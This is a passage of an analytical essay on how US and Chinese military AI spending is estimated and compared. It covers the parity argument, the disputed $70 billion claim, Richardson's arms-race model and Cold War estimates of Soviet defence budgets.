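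Armed forces do benefit from civilian research. The Pentagon uses commercial language models, and many of the PLA's suppliers are young technology companies. But The Next Web exaggerates how easily civilian AI becomes a weapon. CSET found that the PLA had struggled to get some of the data it needed, such as the radar signatures that a system needs to recognise targets. Civilian data such as fashion photographs can't replace these. An army also has to test the software, protect it from interference and connect it to its weapons, and these costs can appear in a military budget.

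Counting every AI company's spending as military would make a comparison of military budgets meaningless. The totals would include the cost of chatbots and shopping recommendations, and would mostly measure the size of each country's technology industry. Defence spending figures don't include the cost of every power station, even though armies depend on electricity.

Civilian AI investment is so large that including it would obscure the military figures. The Hindustan Times cites a Stanford University estimate that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages nearly $8 billion a year, about five times CSET's military figure of $1.6 billion, and it leaves out private investment in both China and the United States. It makes more sense to report civilian AI separately, as a resource that armed forces may be able to draw on.

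### What a good budget figure would still leave out

Even a perfectly accurate figure for military AI spending would not show how much computing power each side has. Export controls make advanced American chips harder for the PLA to buy. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that some computers with the company's chips had been smuggled into China. A buyer who paid a smuggler twice the normal price would spend twice as much for the same computer.

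Annual spending also leaves out what an army already owns. A surveillance system bought in 2019 may still be in daily use, but its purchase price does not appear in the 2026 budget. The Long Term Strategy Group's researchers say of military equipment in general that the Pentagon spends much of its larger budget on maintaining existing forces, while China puts a greater share into new weapons. A country that replaces its AI software every year could spend far more than one that keeps a working system, yet gain little extra capability.

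How well a ministry buys things also affects the comparison. Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article in which three CSET researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, describe American defence procurement as historically "glacial". In China, subsidies and tax incentives encourage technology companies to adapt civilian products for the PLA. This help can speed up military adoption without appearing in a military AI budget.

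Soldiers then have to learn to use what they receive. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), less than 2 per cent of American investment in autonomous warfare goes to doctrine and integration. The journal also warns that the armed services have no shared framework for commanding large autonomous formations, and that their training does not yet produce leaders who can turn a commander's intentions into instructions for machines.

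In 2003 the American military's partly automated Patriot air defence system killed friendly forces. Konaev and colleagues recount that investigators blamed this partly on "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Buying more Patriots would not have fixed this problem, but the extra systems would have counted as an advantage in a budget comparison.

### Whether capability assessments agree with the money

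CSIS calls defence spending one of the most direct ways to measure a country's potential military capability. Recent AI spending suggests an American lead on most of the comparisons above, but more direct assessments of capability from 2026 describe a much closer contest.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told the South China Morning Post that the Pentagon believes it is ahead in military technology overall, but nobody is "really confident that the US is in the lead on military AI specifically". She thought both countries were struggling to get value from military AI. China designs its systems to work together from the start, which helps integration but may discourage designers from finding other uses. American developers have more freedom to experiment, but the military then has to make their separate products work together.

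CSET's Samuel Bresnick saw a "big advantage" for China in manufacturing because it can produce military equipment quickly and in large quantities. That matters more for cheap drones, which an army may need to replace by the thousands, than for software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

The gap between the two countries' AI models is also small. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly three to six months, while estimates from the research group Epoch AI are closer to seven. The article describes such a lead as almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. An army that quickly adopts a slightly older model could easily have better AI in the field than one that waits for the newest.

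Small Wars Journal warns that the United States could outspend both Russia and China and still fall behind. Russia is adapting its drones in combat and China is studying the results, while the United States has no equivalent of Ukraine's rapid feedback between soldiers and developers.

These assessments conflict with the spending ratios, but they are not strong enough to overturn them. They are expert judgements about doctrine, factories and procurement, and none reports a test of American and Chinese military systems under the same conditions. Timing may also explain some of the conflict, because the largest American sums were still requests in 2026, and money Congress has not granted can't yet have produced any capability. Europe is even harder to compare, because these assessments concentrate on the United States and its two main rivals.

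## How spending figures are used to argue for matching a rival

An estimate of a rival's military AI spending often serves as evidence that a country should spend more itself. The parity argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival spends more on military AI than our country does, or is about to.
2. Spending produces military capability.
3. A gap in capability is dangerous.
4. So our country must spend at least as much as the rival.

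Speakers often give only the number in the first premise and leave the audience to supply the rest of the argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Speed, Disruption, and Scale* does state the third premise, warning that nations that fall behind in new technologies will probably lack important foundations of economic and military power.

### The $70 billion claim

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. That implies growth of about 80 per cent a year for three years. Jamieson's method is not public.

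Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Jamieson offered these figures as context for China's goal of building a $150 billion domestic AI industry by 2030. The $70 billion therefore probably covered the whole Chinese AI market, most of it civilian.

Jamieson also told the audience to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending", according to *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018). The article made that comparison using Govini's estimate that the Pentagon spent $7.4 billion on emerging technologies in FY2017, about a third of it on AI. The Next Web (2018) put American spending at "a couple billion".

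A year later, in The Hill's *America is in an AI fight for its life*, the army officer Dan Wood and the defence analyst Bradley Bowman compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned for AI research in FY2020. They called the difference a US "investment shortfall". The ratio is about 18 to 1. It would have been about 76 to 1 if they had used the Pentagon's unclassified figure of $927 million, from the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019).

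Both ratios compare a forecast for a whole country with the research budget of one government department. Acharya and Arnold point out that commentators often treated Jamieson's figure as public R&D, although Jamieson did not mention R&D or even public spending. Their own upper estimate for Chinese defence research on AI in 2018 was $2.7 billion, which is less than the $4 billion that Wood and Bowman used for the Pentagon.

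By then, according to MIT Technology Review, the number was circulating in Washington and adding to fears that the United States was badly losing an AI arms race. Foreign Policy (2019) reported that Andrew Yang warned at a Democratic presidential debate that year that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China", citing Chinese data and research investment.

The claim seems to have changed the debate more than the Pentagon's budget. Official AI funding had been growing since FY2016, before Jamieson's speech, and the official request then fell for FY2021. The official total is incomplete, though, and AI spending outside it may have risen.

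### From a floor to a headline

In 2021 CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* replaced the $70 billion figure with a much smaller one, which the press then used to compare Chinese and US spending. The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* reported that the PLA appeared to spend about as much on AI as the US military. It also said that nobody had substantiated the $70 billion figure. The South China Morning Post went further, reporting that Chinese spending "may be higher than America's" and that China might have an edge in AI research, although the contracts were mostly for equipment.

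CSET's minimum estimate of $1.6 billion for China is higher than its US figures only if the comparison excludes US spending on autonomous systems but includes Chinese spending on drones.

*We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, an opinion article by a member of the CSET team, estimated that China and the United States were spending similar sums on military AI, probably above $1.6 billion each. The article thus applied an uncertain minimum estimate for China to both countries.

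However, the article recommended better export controls and more money to enforce them, not that the Pentagon match China. It did so because the researchers had found American-designed chips in Chinese military systems, and because fewer than 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers were on the main US trade blacklist. Those proposals would be just as reasonable if China spent half as much.

### Winning the race in 2026

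American officials used to be more careful about the phrase "arms race". In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a Pentagon under secretary, called for more AI investment but said of an AI arms race that "we're not yet in it" (quoted in Scharre, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, 2021). Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, called China the "pacing competitor" in AI but rejected an arms-race approach (Military Times, *China's AI ambitions are driving US innovation. So what's America's hold up*, 2018).

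By 2026 the Department of War was presenting the AI Arsenal, its $46.0 billion plan for data centres and supercomputers, as a way "to win the AI arms race". That passage gives no figure for Chinese spending. The same chapter cites a presidential order to maintain America's "global AI dominance". This is a more ambitious goal than parity, and it sets no point at which the country can stop raising its budget, even after it has caught up with a rival.

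Yue Gang, a former PLA colonel, described a response to a spending gap other than matching it. He told the South China Morning Post that the United States was still by far the biggest spender on defence, but that China and Russia had responded by concentrating on fields it may have neglected, such as hypersonic weapons. He also said that the 1991 Gulf War had convinced China of the need for advanced technology, so in his account China was reacting to how American weapons performed in combat rather than to their cost.

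Clear European examples of the parity argument for military AI are harder to find. Some of the pressure on European budgets comes from the United States, whose Department of War wants allies to spend 5 per cent of their economic output on defence, regardless of how much any rival spends on AI.

### The case for matching

The strongest argument for matching a rival's spending is that extra spending is insurance in case the rival is hiding a large programme. This argument does not require an accurate estimate of what the rival spends.

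In an invented example, a country can spend either $2 billion or $10 billion a year on military AI. It sees a 20 per cent chance that a secretive rival is spending $10 billion, and expects that falling far behind such a rival would cost it $60 billion. Spending the extra $8 billion would avoid an expected loss of $12 billion, so it is worthwhile, as it would be at any chance above about 13 per cent. The calculation assumes that the money would prevent the loss and that the rival would not respond by spending more.

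Estimates of a secretive rival's military spending can be too low. A Department of Defense (1975) memo argued that the Soviet military was probably absorbing 10 to 20 per cent of national output, not the 6 to 8 per cent estimated in past CIA studies. A year later the CIA raised its estimate to between 11 and 13 per cent.

Long lead times strengthen the case for matching a rival. Scharre notes that the F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first concept to operational deployment. A country that waits for proof of a rival's progress may therefore start too late. In AI, this argument applies more to data centres and aircraft than to software, which a developer can update in weeks.

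A government can also set a spending target without copying a rival's budget. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise it, recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI R&D by 2025. The target doesn't change when estimates of China's spending are revised, but whether the Pentagon met it depends on what counts as AI. The Pentagon fell far short by the official count of $1.8 billion for FY2025, but it requested more than twice the target by Deltek's count of $19.8 billion, which covers R&D for programmes that use AI.

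In *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Beaver (2024) argues that lawmakers will compare the US and Chinese budgets anyway, so the US government should rebuild the offices that once estimated Soviet spending, have them estimate China's, and publish the results. This is a good argument for better estimates, but it doesn't show that the two budgets should be equal.

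### Why matching may be the wrong response

A rival's spending does not determine how much a country needs to spend in reply. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA collection on its analysis of the Soviet Union, describes a Cold War calculation of what it would cost to defend against a nuclear attack. To protect 40 per cent of its industry, the United States would have had to match every extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on attack forces. Protecting 60 per cent would have taken $2 for each of those dollars, and protecting 70 per cent would have taken $3.

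Spending more can also make both sides less safe. One state arms to protect itself, and its rival feels threatened and arms too, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks that term describes military AI better than "arms race" does. In Foreign Affairs (2019), he argued that the real danger was a perceived race that would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than falling behind.

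Rushing can cause accidents. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Fear of a rival could put testers of military AI under similar pressure, although the pressure on the V-22 programme came from a funding deadline.

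The security dilemma does not rule out matching a rival's spending. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming can be rational even when a rival will respond, for example because it strengthens deterrence. The parity argument omits the rival's likely response, which is a drawback to weigh against that benefit.

Someone who wants a larger budget can also cite whichever measure shows the rival ahead. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists deployed military systems, R&D spending, manufacturing and business adoption as possible measures of an AI race, and warns that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

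### Is the spending large enough for an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more rival nations to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 25 per cent.

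Scharre cited an estimate of $5 billion for the Pentagon's AI research in FY2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling AI spending in one year would therefore raise the whole defence budget by only about 0.7 per cent.

The FY2027 request weakens this argument. The $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2 is 4.0 per cent of the $1,450 billion total, nearly six times the share that Scharre cited. Without the AI Arsenal, the share is 0.9 per cent, not much higher than in 2020. The AI Arsenal equals 4.6 per cent of the FY2026 budget, which is about how much defence spending grows in a normal year.

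The full request would have raised the Pentagon's budget by 44 per cent, far above Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent. But Congress had not approved the mandatory part by early December 2026, and the discretionary request of $1,100 billion was only 9 per cent above the FY2026 total, before adjusting for inflation. China's official defence budget rose by 7 per cent in 2026. Both increases are below the threshold, so Scharre's conclusion still holds by Wallace's definition unless Congress provides most of the remaining money and China's spending also grows faster.

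However, the definition does not work well for a small category of spending. If two countries each doubled a $1 billion AI budget every year for three years, each would end up spending $8 billion a year. That would look very much like a race in AI, but $8 billion is still less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Detecting such a race would require reliable growth rates for AI spending itself, which neither country publishes.

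### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, developed a mathematical model of arms races after serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. It describes how two countries' levels of arms, x and y, change over time:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms are growing. In the first equation, a measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, m measures how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and g stands for grievances or ambitions that lead it to arm whatever the rival does. In the second equation, b, n and h have the same meanings for the second country.

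Spending in the arms race levels off if mn is greater than ab. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms. The first eventually responds by adding a/m units, and the second responds to each of those by adding b/n units. One full round of reactions therefore turns 1 unit into ab/(mn) units. Each round is smaller than the last if that ratio is less than 1, but spending grows without limit if it is more than 1.

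If each country believes the other has k times as many arms as it really does, the first reacts to ky instead of y, and the second to kx instead of x. Each reaction is k times as strong, so a full round of reactions is k² times as strong, and the race is stable only if mn > k²ab.

Olinick (2024), in *Using An Arms Race Model To Illustrate Key Concepts and Techniques*, gives a stable example with a = 4, m = 5, g = 1, b = 3, n = 4 and h = 2. Here mn is 20 and ab is 12. Adding overestimates to this example gives the following results:

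| Each side overestimates the other by | k²ab | mn | Where the arms levels settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | 20 | 1.5 and 1.6 |
| 20% | 17.3 | 20 | 5.0 and 5.0 |
| 50% | 27.0 | 20 | Nowhere: both keep growing |

The race becomes unstable once both countries overestimate each other by more than about 29 per cent. The 20 per cent error leaves the race stable but still more than triples both countries' arms. If only one country overestimates the other, stability requires only that mn > kab, which holds up to an error of about 67 per cent, so accurate information on one side helps both countries.

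In the model, if both governments only try to match each other, then a = m and b = n, so ab equals mn and the race is on the edge of instability. If either government then overestimates the other's spending at all, both budgets grow without limit. If each wants to be ahead, the race is unstable even when both know exactly what the other spends.

These results come from a very simple model, and the numbers in the example do not describe real countries. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) notes that Richardson said the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The basic equations only partly reflect the fact that governments deliberate and run out of money. Adding a third country can make a race unstable even when each pair would be stable on its own.

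The evidence for the model is also weak. Richardson tested it on military spending before the First World War and found the fast growth it allows for. But arms budgets can grow just as fast because of pressure from a country's own defence industry, or because both countries fear a third. Smith finds little evidence of stable equations of this kind in spending data. Spending by India and Pakistan had seemed to fit the model, but it stopped fitting after 1997, around the time they tested nuclear weapons. Results also change with the exchange rate a researcher uses, which is a serious problem for applying the model to China and the United States.

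### American estimates of Soviet spending

The United States faced many of the same problems during the decades it spent estimating the secretive Soviet Union's military budget. In 1971 the Pentagon said the Soviets were spending about $10 billion a year on military R&D, compared with $7 billion for the United States. The General Accounting Office's *Comparison Of Military Research And Development Expenditures* (1971) examined that claim for a Senate subcommittee.

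Intelligence analysts started from the part of the Soviet science budget that the government did not itemise, much as Acharya and Arnold later did for China. The Soviet Union stopped publishing the necessary breakdown after 1957, so the analysts extended the 1950–1957 trend into later years. They converted the result at $2 to the ruble, although private studies had used rates from $1.30 to $3.50. At $1.30, the Soviet figure would have been below the American one. The auditors thought the method might reveal trends but had reservations about using it to measure a "spending gap".

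The best-known estimates compared the total defence efforts of the Soviet Union and the United States. The CIA's *Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1970-79* (1980) calculated what it would cost to build, staff and operate the Soviet forces at American prices. The figure for 1979 was $165 billion, about 50 per cent more than the $108 billion the United States spent.

That method makes a rival look bigger, because countries use more of whatever is cheap for them. The Soviet Union had about 4.3 million people in uniform, twice as many as the United States, and paid them far less. The CIA valued them all at American rates of pay. An invented example with AI engineers and servers shows how strong this effect can be:

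| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 | 100 |
| Servers | 60 | 10 |
| Cost at A's prices ($200,000 per engineer, $100,000 per server) | $10 million | $21 million |
| Cost at B's prices (300,000 yuan per engineer, 900,000 yuan per server) | 60 million yuan | 39 million yuan |

Country B's programme is about twice as large as Country A's when both are measured at A's prices, but about a third smaller at B's prices. Both comparisons are correct, so a politician in either country could use their own country's prices to show that the rival is ahead.

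The choice of currency explained part of the gap between estimates of Soviet and American defence spending, but not all of it. Even when the CIA measured both sides in rubles, which exaggerates the American side, it found Soviet defence activities about 30 per cent larger. The CIA explained this bias in its report and warned against using the totals alone to judge which forces were more effective. The estimates of Soviet spending may also have been too high for other reasons. A committee that reviewed them for the House of Representatives had "serious reservations" about some of the methods, and Holzman (1994), in *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare*, thought even that criticism was too lenient.

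The public often misunderstood revisions to spending estimates. When the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet military burden in 1976, about 90 per cent of the increase in rubles came from new information about Soviet prices and costs, not from the discovery of larger programmes. Soviet forces cost the Soviet economy more than the agency had thought, but they were no stronger. Business Week took the revision to mean that the Soviet Union had been giving military strength a growing priority during a period of supposedly better relations.

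American leaders used estimates of Soviet military spending to argue for parity. According to Beaver, Donald Rumsfeld, as defence secretary in the 1970s, gave briefings on Soviet spending to argue against budget cuts, and President Reagan cited CIA figures in support of a military build-up. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, said in 1983, "You've got to build your budget on the Russian budget."

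That same year the CIA announced that Soviet weapons purchases had been flat since 1976. Until 1982 it had reported that total defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. The new estimate corrected an overestimate that had lasted for years, but senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon strongly resisted it, according to *Watching the Bear*, because it arrived just as Reagan's build-up was gaining momentum.

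Estimates that relied on official Soviet statistics rather than the CIA's approach were not necessarily more accurate, because they understated Soviet spending. Beaver notes that SIPRI reported flat and then slightly falling Soviet spending in the 1970s, and had to revise its figures sharply upwards in 1979.

Beaver wants analysts to use the CIA's method on China, listing its forces item by item and pricing each one. The Long Term Strategy Group's estimate of Chinese equipment spending already uses a similar method, so it probably has a similar bias. The method would also be harder to apply to AI. American intelligence could count the tanks and missiles the Soviet Union was building, but a satellite photograph of a Chinese drone doesn't show whether a pilot or a machine-learning model is steering it.
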